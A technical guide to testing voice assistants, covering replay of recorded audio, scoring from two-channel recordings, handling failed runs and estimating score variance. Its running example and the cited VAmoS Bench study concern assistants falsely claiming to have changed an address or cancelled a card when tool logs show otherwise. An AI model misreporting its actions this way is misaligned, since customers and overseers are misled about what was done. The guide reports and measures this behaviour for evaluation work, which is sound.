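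The caller also has to be the same in the simulated and real-time runs. A language model that works well as the caller on a simulated clock may be too slow for a live call, but replacing it only in the real-time runs would spoil the comparison. When Bhosale and colleagues tested GPT-Realtime-2.1 with three different language models as the caller, its success rate ranged from 27% to 58%, with 45 conversations for each caller. The difference in success rate between the two clocks could easily be smaller than that. It is safer to use the faster caller in both sets, even if it is the weaker one.

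Suppose the shop obtains the following results for its address scenario. The middle row uses the simulated clock but holds back the tool result.

| Clock | Tool result arrives | Runs | False confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | on the next tick | 400 | 8 (2%) |
| Simulated | after 30 ticks (6 seconds) | 400 | 22 (5.5%) |
| Real time | after about 6 seconds | 400 | 24 (6%) |

The rate in real time is four percentage points higher than on the simulated clock with an instant tool. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for this difference is roughly one to seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Delaying the tool result closes all but half a point of the gap, and chance could easily explain the rest. The wait for the tool is therefore probably the cause, and the shop can study the fault further on the simulated clock, provided it keeps the delay.

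If the middle row had shown 9 false confirmations instead of 22, the tool's delay would not explain the gap. The next candidates would be the assistant's computing time and network delay, which the tester could imitate by holding back the assistant's speech by a few ticks. If the simple questions without tools also went differently on the two clocks, the harness would be a more likely cause than the assistant. The service may not measure time by the audio it receives, or the real-time sender may be falling behind.

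Similar rates in the top and bottom rows would be reassuring but not conclusive. With 8 false confirmations on one clock and 9 on the other, the true rates could still differ by about two percentage points, which is as large as the lower rate. The shop could reasonably keep using the simulated clock to compare versions of its assistant, since any distortion would probably affect both versions similarly. That assumption becomes risky if the new version reasons for longer or calls tools more often than the old one. The shop should then run both versions in real time too and check whether the same one does better.

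## Replaying recorded audio

A simulated clock controls the timing of the audio, but a caller run by a language model still words its lines differently in every run. Recorded audio removes that variation. In direct replay, the tester streams a fixed recording whatever the assistant says. In triggered replay, the tester plays each recorded line only after the assistant does something that should come before it. In context replay, the tester restores the earlier part of a conversation and plays only the next line.

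Direct replay suits tests of behaviour such as waiting through a caller's pause, and triggered replay suits tests of reactions to interruptions. Context replay suits tests of behaviour that appears late in a call, like the shop's false confirmations. None of the three works well when the caller's words have to depend on what the assistant says, so those tests need a caller that can react.

### Direct replay

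In their direct replay tests, Dong and colleagues open a new session for each recording so that nothing carries over from the previous one. They measure time from the first sample of input, not from when the connection opens, and keep observing for 15 seconds after the caller's audio ends.

The zero point matters because some of their time limits are short. In one condition, the assistant has to start a substantive reply within half a second of the caller's last word. A reply after 0.4 seconds should pass, but if the timeline starts when the connection opens and the recording starts 0.3 seconds later, a scorer that ignores the gap measures 0.7 seconds and records a failure. On average, the 14 models passed 8% of the time in this condition and 61% in one that allowed three seconds. The two conditions use different recordings, but many replies probably miss the shorter limit narrowly, so a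 timing error of this size could change the score considerably.

The observation period also has to suit the task. If the shop's database sometimes takes 20 seconds to change an address, a 15-second limit would end some runs before an honest assistant could confirm the change.

OpenAI's single-turn tests for GPT-Live start with synthetic speech and then move to recordings, preferably of real people. In one scenario used at both stages, the caller asks for a table on August 7 and corrects the date to August 6 in the same sentence. The assistant passes if it creates exactly one reservation, for August 6, and confirms it only after the tool has succeeded. If it passes with synthetic speech but fails with a human recording of the same request, the failure is more likely to come from what it heard than from how it reasoned or used its tools.

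OpenAI's earlier evaluation guide, written for the Realtime interface, recommends keeping the audio bytes, preprocessing, codec, chunk size and turn-detection settings the same in every run. The guide also permits streaming faster than real time when latency doesn't matter, but GPT-Live doesn't allow this.

A single recorded line can reveal a false confirmation. For example, the shop can play "Could you send it to fourteen Mill Lane instead?" without giving an order number. The assistant should ask for the number and leave every order unchanged, so it fails if it says the address has changed. But OpenAI warns that its single-turn tests can't establish how an assistant handles clarification over several turns, yields to an interruption or recovers from a misunderstanding.

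GPT-Live doesn't signal when a reply is complete, so OpenAI's test harness has to infer it. After the voice model delegates work, the harness waits for a new spoken turn that starts after the result is available. If the assistant says "One moment" and goes on to the confirmation without pausing, the harness may count both as one turn that began before the result was available, and time out even though the answer was valid. Testers should listen to timed-out runs before counting them as failures.

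### Triggered replay

Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *EchoChain*, test whether voice models can revise an answer when the caller interrupts with new information. Their program plays the interruption a fixed time after the assistant begins to speak. A language model writes the caller's lines during the conversation, but a speech synthesizer produces both the request and the interruption before the program plays either, so slow synthesis can't delay the interruption. Because the language model writes the interruption before the assistant has replied, the researchers instruct it not to rely on the assistant's exact wording.

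Even so, the same interruption can pose different problems. In one conversation, the assistant had suggested barbecue crisps with ginger beer, or beef jerky with iced black tea, and the caller asked it to pick one. The caller then interrupted to rule out caffeine so late in the day. GPT-Realtime had picked the tea, so it had to change its answer, and did. Gemini had picked the ginger beer and only had to keep its choice. Grok had also picked the ginger beer, but it switched to the tea after the interruption, even though it had just pointed out that the tea contains caffeine. Two runs of a single model could differ in the same way. The tester should therefore log what the assistant said before each interruption and compare runs in which it had made the same choice.

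*DuplexLedger* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a test of what full-duplex models remember, uses a stricter trigger. Its program waits for 500 milliseconds of continuous assistant speech before it plays an interruption, and for 800 milliseconds of it before it plays a backchannel, a short acknowledgement such as "okay" that doesn't try to take the turn. Suppose the assistant says "Sure" for 300 milliseconds, is silent until 1.0 second, and then gives a long answer. A timer that started with "Sure" and ran for half a second would play the interruption into the silence. Under the *DuplexLedger* rule, the interruption starts at about 1.5 seconds, half a second into the answer. The start time can still vary slightly, because the program checks for speech every 20 milliseconds and sends audio in 80-millisecond chunks.

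If the assistant doesn't speak for long enough within ten seconds, the program leaves the interruption out and labels it "unrealized". Without this label, a silent model would seem to have handled an interruption that never happened. Among Li and colleagues' models, the share of planned events that took place ranged from 45% for Moshi to 94% for PersonaPlex. These figures also include pauses and remarks to other people, which don't depend on the trigger. A high share isn't a sign of quality, because a model that keeps talking gives the program many chances to interrupt it. PersonaPlex stopped within 0.8 seconds of an interruption only 16% of the time, the lowest rate of the five models.

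A missing interruption can also invalidate a later question. Suppose the caller first gives the address as fourteen Mill Lane, and a recorded interruption corrects it to number forty. If the assistant's replies are too short to trigger the interruption, the correction never plays. When the test later asks for the address, the assistant answers "fourteen" and the scorer marks it wrong. Li and colleagues include such questions in their memory scores, and acknowledge that the scores therefore mix memory failures with cases where the assistant never received the information. The shop should report the score over all planned runs and, separately, the score over runs in which the correction played.

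Comparing two models on the second score needs care, because each may have received a different set of interruptions. For example, Dong and colleagues measured Moshi's stopping times on 96 trials and MiniCPM-o's on 167, presumably because Moshi was more often silent when the recording began. It would be fairer to compare the models only on trials in which both were interrupted.

Dong and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.4, to choose when to interrupt the assistant. Their program first plays a recorded opening to get the assistant talking. Once a second, GPT-5.4 reads the assistant's transcript, which is held back to match the audio played so far, and decides whether to start the fixed interruption. If GPT-5.4 finds no suitable moment in the time allowed, the program plays the interruption anyway, and the trial counts only if the assistant was speaking.

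Letting GPT-5.4 choose when to interrupt should produce more sensible interruptions than a timer. For example, a request to repeat the delivery date can wait until the assistant has mentioned one. But GPT-5.4's choice may vary between runs, and one changed decision moves the interruption by a second or more. A fixed delay is better for measuring how fast the assistant stops, while a chosen moment is better for testing whether it understood why the caller interrupted. In either case, the tester should log where in the assistant's speech each interruption occurs.

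### Context replay

To test the shop's false confirmation directly, the tester can load the earlier exchanges into a new session as text and play only the caller's last line. GPT-Live accepts up to 128 earlier messages totaling up to 8,192 tokens, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*. These limits are ample for a call like this one.

The new session has neither the earlier audio nor any pending work, and either gap could hide the fault. Suppose the assistant originally misheard "fourteen" as "forty". A written history with the right number corrects the mistake, so the failure disappears. Or suppose the assistant tends to confirm an address change while it is still running. The written history can include "I'm changing that now", but no tool is running in the new session, so there is no unfinished change for the assistant to confirm too early.

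Other services lose other parts of the history. Pydantic, whose software library connects to several live speech services, explains that Gemini's live interface can't accept earlier tool calls in their original form, so the library inserts them as readable text. This is a drawback in a test of false confirmations, where the assistant has to judge from the history whether a tool has run.

GPT-Live also lets testers copy a conversation more closely, by starting new sessions, called forks, from a stored one. The tester holds the conversation once, stopping just before the decision, then ends the session and stores it. Each fork can receive the same next recording, so the tester can collect many continuations of a single call. The tester has to reset the order in the shop's own database before each fork.

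A fork keeps the stored session's voice model, voice and original instructions, so the shop can use forks to compare backend settings but not two voice models. OpenAI tells developers to finish any backend work before closing the original session, which rules out a test that begins while a tool is running. Stored sessions expire after 30 days, so a permanent test also needs a text version. OpenAI's technical reference, *Fork WebSocket*, calls the starting point "stored conversation state", but it isn't clear whether this includes everything the voice model had computed by the end of the call.

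With a local model, the tester can replace the model's side of the earlier conversation with a reference recording. At each step, the model computes its next token as usual, but the software discards it and inserts the one from the recording. The model then continues as if it had spoken the reference words itself. *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025) uses this method to score the quality of replies over several turns, so that the caller's fixed lines always follow the intended assistant turns.

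The benchmark first uses GPT-4o to divide continuous, overlapping speech into turns. Because the divisions varied between attempts, it combines the results of six attempts. Anyone who repeats such a test should reuse the saved divisions, since new ones could change the point at which the model takes over.

A forced history can also be unlike anything the model would have said, such as a reference conversation that starts with the address when the shop's assistant always asks for the order number first. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) notes that a mismatch between the caller's lines and the model's own history may affect timing as well as content. It therefore compares a model's timing on a single turn with its timing after a history it produced itself and after a reference history. The shop can do the same with a local model. If false confirmations are common after the assistant's own history and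 rare after the reference one, something the assistant said earlier probably caused them.

Modi and colleagues combine context replay with their timed interruptions. When one model appears to fail, they give the earlier conversation to the other three models as text and replay the failed exchange as audio. The model that failed therefore had a live history while the others had a written one, although the paper describes the conditions as identical. The selection of conversations matters even more, because a conversation enters the benchmark only after some model has failed in it. The published pass rates, from 16.5% for Gemini to 48.5% for Grok, are therefore probably lower than the models would achieve on new conversations of the same kind.

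The same selection weakens their evidence that interruptions cause the failures. In 48 conversations, failures fell from 92 to 55 when the caller waited for the assistant to finish before giving the new information. But if these conversations were in the sample because a model had failed when interrupted, rerunning them with the interruptions would probably also have produced fewer than 92 failures. Such a rerun would show how much of the drop comes from removing the interruptions.

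### When the recorded answer no longer fits

Suppose the shop records three lines for its caller: "I'd like to change my delivery address", "It's fourteen Mill Lane" and "Yes, that's right." In the first run, the assistant asks for the new address, reads it back and changes the order. In the second run, it asks for the order number instead, and the recording plays "It's fourteen Mill Lane." The assistant asks for the order number again, and the recording plays "Yes, that's right." If the assistant then says it has updated the address, that statement is false, but no customer would have had this conversation.

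Triggered replay doesn't solve this, because it changes when the caller speaks and not what the caller says. Context replay avoids it only for the first new line. The problem also grows with the length of the call. If the assistant asks the expected question 90% of the time at each of four points, only

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

of the runs reach the end with every recorded answer still in place.

The tester therefore needs a rule for finding the first divergence. Before the test, they write down what must be true when each recorded line starts. For "It's fourteen Mill Lane", the assistant must have just asked for the new address and stopped talking. For "Yes, that's right", it must have read back the correct address and asked whether it is right. After the run, a reviewer checks the lines in order, and the first line whose condition fails marks the divergence. "What's the new address?" and "Where should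 we send it?" both count as asking for the new address. Comparing two runs' transcripts word by word would be too strict, because random sampling changes the wording in almost every run.

The tester can still score everything before that line starts, including the assistant's unexpected question, because the caller still made sense when the assistant asked it. After that point, the tester shouldn't score whether the assistant completed the task, remembered the details or gave a relevant answer. Measures that don't depend on what the caller means remain usable, such as gaps in the assistant's audio or how long the assistant takes to stop when the recorded caller talks over it.

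A false confirmation after the divergence is still an error, because the assistant's statement contradicts the order whatever the caller said. The shop should save it and try to reproduce it with a caller that reacts, but shouldn't include it in the failure rate. A run without a false confirmation doesn't count as a pass either if the recording has stopped fitting the conversation.

The shop should also report how many runs of each version reached each line. Recordings tend to favour the version they were written for. If the caller's lines answer the old assistant's questions, a new assistant that sensibly asks for the order number first will diverge more often. Counting its diverged runs as failures would penalize an improvement, but ignoring them could hide a real fault. One remedy is to put the name, order number and new address in the caller's first line, so the assistant has less to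 ask about. The test is then more repeatable, but no longer covers how the assistant collects those details.

### What replay is still good for

Replaying recorded audio can't be used to estimate how often customers encounter false confirmations, because customers react to what the model says and a recorded caller can't. But many useful questions don't require that estimate.

Replay can isolate regressions, which are faults that a new version introduces. OpenAI's earlier guide recommends using simulated callers to discover failures, then turning each failure into a fixed, scripted test. If both versions receive the same audio with the same chunk boundaries, and the old assistant waits after "fourteen" in all ten runs while the new one interrupts in eight, the shop can rule out the caller as the cause and check next whether the server or its settings have changed.

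Fixed recordings also help test the scorer. The shop can save one conversation in which the assistant truthfully confirmed the change and another in which it confirmed the change but the order stayed the same. Before every set of runs, the shop can have the scorer judge both conversations with their tool logs. If the scorer passes the false confirmation, the shop knows the scoring is at fault without running a new conversation with the assistant.

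The third use is a paired comparison at a single decision. The shop can take 50 saved calls that stop just before the assistant should change the address, and run each version several times per call with the same history and last line. Because both versions get the same calls, differences in difficulty between calls don't distort the comparison. The result applies only to this decision given these histories. A version that does better here might still lead callers into this situation more often, and checking that requires complete conversations.

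The table compares the procedures, with context replay divided by how the tester restores the history.

| Procedure | What it holds fixed | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct replay | The caller's words, voice and timing | Anything that requires the caller to react |
| Triggered replay, fixed delay | The caller's words and voice, and the delay after the assistant starts speaking | Whether the assistant copes with well-chosen interruptions, or with new answers from the caller |
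| Triggered replay, moment chosen by a model | The caller's words and voice | Small differences in timing, or new answers from the caller |
| Context replay from text | The written history and the caller's next line | Effects of earlier audio, pending work or hidden state |
| Context replay from a stored session | The stored conversation, voice model, instructions and the caller's next line | A different voice model, or a decision made while a tool is running |
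| Context replay with forced history | Both sides of the earlier conversation and the caller's next line | Failures that grow out of the assistant's own earlier replies |

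## Scoring the recordings and handling failed runs

The same recording can get different scores depending on how the scoring program counts the caller's turns. In the restaurant booking that OpenAI published, the caller speaks three times and the assistant answers each time, but the reported response rate is 75%. The scoring program counted the caller's farewell ("Wonderful. Thanks so much. Have a great day!") as two chances to respond, and the assistant responded to only one. Counting the farewell once gives three responses out of three, or 100%. OpenAI calls the lower figure a scoring artifact and advises checking the recording before concluding that the assistant missed a response.

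This kind of error isn't unusual. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice systems on 213 scenarios from airline service, healthcare staffing and IT support. The researchers rebuild each conversation from three separate logs, and report that one caller turn can show up as two, especially around interruptions. Their program handles several such cases, and they found few remaining errors in a sample they checked by hand.

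The choice of scoring rule can also change a comparison, even when the scoring contains no errors. In Bogavelli and colleagues' main results, a system passes on accuracy only if it speaks at least 95% of its scored turns correctly and meets certain other conditions. Under that rule, speech-to-speech models passed 30.9% of the time, and systems that chain speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis passed 30.5%. When Bogavelli and colleagues lowered the threshold to 50% and used the same recordings, the speech-to-speech models passed 31.4% of the time and the chained systems 37.2%, a gap of almost six points.

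### Scoring from a two-channel recording

The tester should record the caller and the assistant on separate channels with a shared timeline, and score the recording after the conversation ends. If someone later finds a mistake in the scorer, the tester can then rescore the old conversations instead of running new ones with a model that may have changed. With separate channels, the scorer also doesn't have to work out who is speaking when both talk at once. Bogavelli and colleagues save one file for each speaker and a mixed file for human listeners, and they don't use the mixed file for scoring.

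The start and end of speech should come from this recording. Dong and colleagues take the start of each reply from the recorded audio instead of the provider's turn-detection events, so that the same timing rules apply to every model. The provider's detector may still determine when the assistant replies, but the scoring doesn't use its timestamps. In the shop's case, the old assistant's service might report the end of the caller's speech half a second late, while the new one's reports nothing. Running the same detector on both recordings ensures that they are measured the same way.

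Kim and colleagues publish the settings of such a detector. It measures the loudness of each 80-millisecond frame as a root mean square (RMS). A stretch of speech starts when the RMS rises above 0.010 and ends when it falls below 0.004. The detector drops stretches shorter than 0.16 seconds and merges stretches on the same channel that are at most 0.32 seconds apart. The following invented example compares these two thresholds with a single threshold of 0.010.

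| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Two thresholds | silence | speech | speech | speech | silence | silence | speech | speech | silence |
| One threshold | silence | speech | silence | silence | silence | silence | speech | silence | silence |

With two thresholds, the detector finds stretches of 240 and 160 milliseconds and merges them into one utterance of 560. With one threshold, it finds two stretches of 80 milliseconds, drops both as too short, and detects no speech. The order of the steps also matters, because if the single-threshold detector merged before it dropped, the 320-millisecond gap would be just short enough to merge across, and it would find one utterance of 480 milliseconds. A fixed threshold may also miss parts of a quiet voice, so the tester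 should check the detector by ear on a few recordings of each assistant before the test and then keep its settings fixed.

Further rules turn these stretches of sound into events. Kim and colleagues count a silence of less than one second as a pause and a longer one as the end of a turn. On their grid, 12 silent frames (0.96 seconds) are a pause and 13 (1.04 seconds) end the turn. They also varied two of their backchannel limits, and the overall pattern of results held. This check takes very little work once the recordings exist.

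A scoring rule that suits one test may not suit another. Dong and colleagues treat any stretch of speech with three words or fewer as a backchannel, which is reasonable for a test of turn-taking. But a scorer that used this rule in a different test could miss a false confirmation such as "Address updated", which has only two words.

### Judge variation and conversation variation

A program can measure silences, but many scores come from a language model judge that reads the transcript. The judge may give different verdicts on the same conversation. If it judges each conversation only once, you can't tell whether two runs got different scores because the assistant behaved differently or because the judge did.

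Rescoring the same recordings separates the judge's inconsistency from differences between conversations. Suppose the shop has the judge score 50 recordings three times each, with the same instructions, and the verdicts disagree on four of them. Only the judge can have caused those disagreements, and a person should listen to the four recordings. Bogavelli and colleagues did this on a larger scale for some of their systems. On the measures that used a judge, the judge's inconsistency accounted for 5.5% to 37.5% of the variance in scores, while differences between repeated conversations accounted for 40.4% to 80.4%. The judge's share was smaller, but at 37.5% it is too large to ignore.

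Repeated judging doesn't reveal an error that the judge makes every time. To look for such errors, Kim and colleagues had a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, rejudge every conversation that Claude Opus 5 had scored. The average scores for each pairing of models differed by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models ranked in the same order. The scores differed partly because the judges defined a request differently, with Sonnet more willing to count implicit ones. Five human experts also judged how well models kept to their roles in 100 conversations. Opus agreed with the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 77% to 88% of the time. This is good agreement, though the comparison probably favors Opus, since a majority verdict is less erratic than one expert's.

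Bogavelli and colleagues also report that their judges agreed with human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with one another. But for the text-based measures, the reviewers had seen candidate judges' verdicts, which may have biased their own towards those of the judges. The shop's reviewers should listen to the recordings before they see the judge's verdict.

The judge's instructions for unclear cases also affect the score. Dong and colleagues tell their judge to answer "no" when the evidence is ambiguous. Under this rule, an unclear recording would count as harmless if the shop asked "Did the assistant say that the address had changed?" but as a failure if it asked "Was the assistant truthful?" Because the false confirmation is rare, a few such verdicts could change its measured rate considerably.

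### Checking claims against the tool log

A program can check whether the address changed by comparing the tool log and the final order with the caller's request, and it will give the same result every time. The judge should then only have to decide what the assistant claimed.

Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Bench*, show that a transcript alone would miss cases where an agent misreports its actions. They tested 11 voice agents as card-service assistants for a fictional bank, and their judge read each conversation together with the tool calls and results. In one call, the agent said it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but the log showed one order and no cancellation. In the judge's explanations for 1,290 failed criteria, they found at least 27 clear mismatches between what an agent said and what it did, across 10 of the 11 agents. In 14 of these,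 no tool record supported the claim. Only seven of the 27 came from a criterion that directly required a truthful account, so there may well have been more in calls that the judge was checking for something else.

The tester should also check the audio to confirm that the assistant spoke the whole claim. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that their logs record the text sent to the speech synthesizer, and an interruption may have stopped the assistant before it spoke all of that text.

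### Three ways of treating failed runs

Of the 3,300 calls that Meyer and colleagues made, 57 ended without a verdict, 55 because the call never connected and two because it connected but contained no caller speech. They kept all 57 in the denominator as failures because they treat connection failures as part of a system's end-to-end performance.

This choice affected some agents much more than others. An agent built entirely from NVIDIA models failed to answer 33 of its 300 calls because its speech synthesizer crashed at startup. It completed 43% of all its calls, 28 points less than an agent that used the same framework, Pipecat, with other models. Among answered calls, the gap was 22.7 points. The first gap is more useful for choosing a system to deploy, and the second for judging how well the models handle a conversation. Vapi, a hosted platform, came third with 69.3%, but seven of its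 calls didn't connect. Excluding them would raise its score to 71.0%, level with the leader, although differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Bogavelli and colleagues instead try to remove errors the assistant didn't cause. They rerun a conversation if it failed to start or the connection closed unexpectedly. One model then checks whether the simulated caller followed its instructions, and another checks whether it pronounced names and codes correctly. Across four systems, they regenerated 12% of the conversations because of caller errors. The most common error was hanging up too early, for example in the same turn as giving an essential detail. The reruns keep the caller's mistakes from counting against the assistant, but they would probably also have hidden a startup crash like the one in the NVIDIA agent.

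They make an important exception for conversations that ended because the assistant stopped responding, which they don't rerun. One chained system failed to finish 36.5% of its conversations, mostly because it went silent, compared with 1.4% for GPT-Realtime-1.5. The chained system verified the caller's identity in 65% of all conversations but in 86% of those it finished, while GPT-Realtime-1.5 stayed at about 93% either way. Discarding the unfinished conversations would have shrunk the gap from 28 points to about seven. It would also have raised the chained system's rate of policy violations from 48% to 63%, because the assistant has less time to break a rule in a conversation that stops early.

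Kim and colleagues found that in about 5% of sessions with Raon, the model's text was coherent but its audio was fluent nonsense about something else. To identify these sessions, they transcribed the audio with a speech recognizer and calculated the share of the longer words in Raon's text that appeared in the transcript. They recorded a session again if the share was below 20% in the first 30 seconds and, on a second pass, below 25% over the whole conversation.

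This is fair to the other model in the conversation, which had been answering speech that the transcript didn't contain. It's harder to justify for Raon itself, because Kim and colleagues attribute the fault to the stage that turns Raon's tokens into speech, and a human caller would have heard the nonsense. Raon kept to its role in 68% of conversations with a cooperative partner. If 5% of its sessions had counted as failures, the figure would have been about 65%, still ahead of MiniCPM-o's 62%, so the ranking would probably have stayed the same. Lychee-FD, a model added later, produced garbled audio much more often. For most tasks, Kim and colleagues counted its sessions as failures if the audio was still garbled after five new recordings.

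Garbled audio is also a reason to be careful with a model's own transcript. Dong and colleagues used Raon's text stream for scores that needed a transcript, because irregular timing in its audio made speech recognition less reliable. If the same fault garbled the audio in their sessions, their judge may have scored sensible text for replies that a listener could not have understood.

### How discarding runs biases a rate

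Failed runs can safely be discarded if the cause is unrelated to the assistant, such as a power cut in the tester's office, but discarding them biases the comparison if one assistant causes more failures than the other. Suppose the shop plans 200 runs of each assistant, and the new one often takes so long over the address change that the run times out. Discarding those runs would make the new assistant look better than it is.

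| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Planned runs | 200 | 200 |
| Timed out | 2 | 30 |
| Passed | 190 | 164 |
| False confirmations | 8 | 6 |
| Pass rate without timed-out runs | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Pass rate with timed-out runs as failures | 95.0% | 82.0% |

The new assistant is 13 points worse when the timed-out runs are included, but excluding them makes it look slightly better. Repeating each timed-out run until it finishes would have about the same effect as excluding it, because the repeated runs would pass at about the same rate as the other finished ones.

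The rate of false confirmations needs different treatment, since a timed-out run might have gone on to produce one. The shop can calculate the rate as if none of the timed-out runs contained a false confirmation, and again as if all of them did. This gives a range of 4% to 5% for the old assistant and 3% to 18% for the new one, so the test can't show which makes fewer false confirmations. The shop would have to find out why the runs timed out, then repeat the test with a longer time limit for both assistants.

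### Rules to fix before the test

The shop should write down what makes a run invalid before it sees any results. A run could be invalid because the caller's audio never reached the assistant, the simulated caller gave the wrong address, or one channel of the recording is missing. Silence, crashes and garbled speech from the assistant are results and should stay in. A run in which a planned interruption never played is valid, but provides no evidence about interruptions. Dropped connections are harder to classify. The rule might count one as a failure by the assistant if the provider's server closed the connection, and otherwise treat the run as invalid.

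OpenAI suggests classifying each failure as a fault in the assistant, a problem with the infrastructure or evidence, or a fault in the grader. A grader fault calls for rescoring the existing recording, not running a new conversation.

A program should decide whether a run is valid wherever possible. A reviewer who doesn't know the score or which version of the assistant was running should decide the remaining cases. The reviewer should check passes as well as failures, because people tend to look for an excuse when a run fails, and a simulated caller that gave the wrong address in a successful run would otherwise go unnoticed. Bogavelli and colleagues avoid this problem by checking every conversation before scoring it, but the model that checks the caller's behaviour is also given the assistant's tool calls, which could influence its judgement.

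The shop should allow the same number of retries for every assistant, perhaps two, and keep the recordings of the failed attempts. If the last retry is also invalid, the run counts as missing. The shop should publish the number of invalid runs for each assistant, because a confusing assistant may cause the caller to make more errors. It should also report the main rate twice, once without the invalid and missing runs and once with them counted as failures, and tell readers if the two rates lead to different conclusions.

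### What to save

To let another team rescore the test, the shop should save:

- the uncompressed audio of every attempt, with the caller and the assistant on separate channels, including silences and discarded runs
- the assistant's own text and any transcript made from the audio, with the name and version of the speech recognizer
- a log of tool calls, their arguments and results, and playback and interruption times, all on the same timeline as the audio
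- the shop's database before and after each run
- the scoring code, with the speech detector's thresholds, minimum lengths, merging rule and order of steps
- the judge's model version and full instructions, and every verdict with its explanation
- a list of all planned runs that shows which were invalid, why, who decided, and how many retries followed.

To let them rerun it, the shop should add:

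- the scenarios, with the caller's instructions, the assistant's instructions and tools, and the passing criteria
- the caller's recordings, or the model, voice and settings that produced its speech
- the exact model identifiers and the dates of the test, especially for a general name such as `grok-voice-latest`, which Dong and colleagues used between September 6 and 13, 2026
- the session configuration that the server returned, including turn detection and noise reduction
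- the connection type, chunk size, playback buffer, clock and tick length, and the silence sent before each recording
- all seeds and sampling settings and, for local models, the weights, software versions and hardware
- the code of the test program, including its time limits and rules for retries.

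## Estimating how much scores vary between runs

Suppose the shop scores its recordings and finds that the new assistant passed 77% of its runs and the old one 70%. The new assistant may be better, or the seven-point difference may be due to chance. To tell, the shop needs to know how much a score varies when the assistant hasn't changed. This variation comes from the choice of scenarios, differences between runs of the same scenario, and the judge.

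### Scenarios, runs and judgements

Imagine that half of the shop's scenarios are easy and the assistant passes them 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and it passes them 30% of the time. The overall pass rate is 60%. A pass-or-fail result with pass rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Runs of an easy scenario have a variance of 0.09 and runs of a hard one 0.21, which average 0.15. The remaining 0.09 comes from differences between scenarios, and its share of the total is

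ρ = 0.09/0.24 = 0.375

This share is called the intraclass correlation, and it measures how similar two runs of the same scenario are. It is 0 when a pass in one run doesn't help predict the result of the next, and 1 when each scenario either always passes or always fails.

A judge's inconsistency adds a third component. With N scenarios, m runs of each and q judgements per run, the variance of the average score is

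σ_s²/N + σ_r²/(N·m) + σ_j²/(N·m·q)

where σ_s², σ_r² and σ_j² are the variances due to scenarios, runs and judgements. More judgements reduce only the last term and more runs reduce the last two, while more scenarios reduce all three.

### The EVA-Bench reliability study

Bogavelli and colleagues estimated these components for four of their 12 systems, two speech-to-speech and two chained. Each system ran each of the 213 scenarios five times, and the judge scored each run three times on the measures that required a judge. For each system and measure, they fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates how much variance arises at each level. The model treats judgements as nested within runs and runs as nested within scenarios. It has a separate term for average differences between the three subject areas, so these don't count as variance between scenarios.

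The table gives the range across the four systems for six of the nine measures.

| Measure | Scenarios | Runs | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 33–47% | 53–67% | none |
| Turn-taking | 7–22% | 78–93% | none |
| Conversation completion | 0–15% | 85–100% | none |
| Faithfulness to policy and tool results | 21–42% | 40–65% | 14–21% |
| Conversation progress | 4–21% | 54–59% | 23–37% |
| Conciseness | 8–26% | 42–57% | 30–38% |

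Across all nine measures, repeated runs contributed 53% to 100% of the variance in scores calculated by a program and 40% to 80% in scores given by a judge. The paper describes the runs' share as consistently larger than the scenarios' share. The one small exception is GPT-Realtime-1.5's faithfulness, where scenarios contributed 41.9% and runs 40.4%. The scenario hardly affected whether a conversation reached its end, so failures to finish seem to happen almost at random.

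Runs can account for a large share of a score's variance even when the score varies little between runs. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, runs contributed 80% of the variance in how accurately it spoke names and codes, and 58% of the variance in task completion. But the total variance in task completion was so much larger that its variance between runs was more than 50 times that of speech accuracy.

Bogavelli and colleagues attribute the variance between runs to randomness in the assistant's behaviour. This seems too strong, because their simulated caller also varies between runs, and the validation checks don't remove ordinary differences in the caller's wording. To estimate how much of the variance comes from the assistant, a tester could replay the same recorded line after the same conversation history and measure how much variation remains.

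In a separate analysis that pooled the systems, the intraclass correlation for task completion was 0.27 to 0.31, depending on the subject area. This is lower than the 0.33 to 0.47 for single systems because the scenarios that are hard differ from system to system. Excluding average differences between systems, about 28% of the variance in the airline scenarios came from difficulty that the systems shared, 12% from difficulty specific to one system, and 60% from variation between repeated runs. For a test of a single system, the intraclass correlation is the sum of the first two shares, or about 0.4.

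### How much information repeated runs add

Because runs of the same scenario resemble each other, ten runs of one scenario carry less information about the assistant in general than single runs of ten scenarios. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 scenarios, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 1,000 conversations therefore provide about as much information as 1,000/3.7, or 270, independent ones. The table shows the 95% margin of error, at a pass rate of 50%, for other ways of dividing 1,000 conversations between scenarios and runs.

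| Scenarios | Runs of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent conversations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.2 | 455 | ±4.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.7 | 270 | ±6.0 points |
| 20 | 50 | 15.7 | 64 | ±12.3 points |

A tester who treated the 1,000 conversations in the third row as independent would report a margin of error of about three points instead of the correct six. More runs of the same 100 scenarios would help very little, because even an unlimited number would give only as much precision as 333 independent conversations (100/0.3).

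### When to add scenarios and when to add runs

GPT-Realtime-1.5's score for conversation progress shows what each kind of addition achieves. Scenarios contributed 19.0% of its variance, runs 54.4% and the judge 26.6%. Starting from 213 scenarios with five runs each and one judgement per run, the formula gives these reductions in the standard error:

- Judging every recording three times reduces it by about 5%.
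- Doubling the runs to ten per scenario reduces it by about 12%.
- Doubling the scenarios to 426 reduces it by about 29%.

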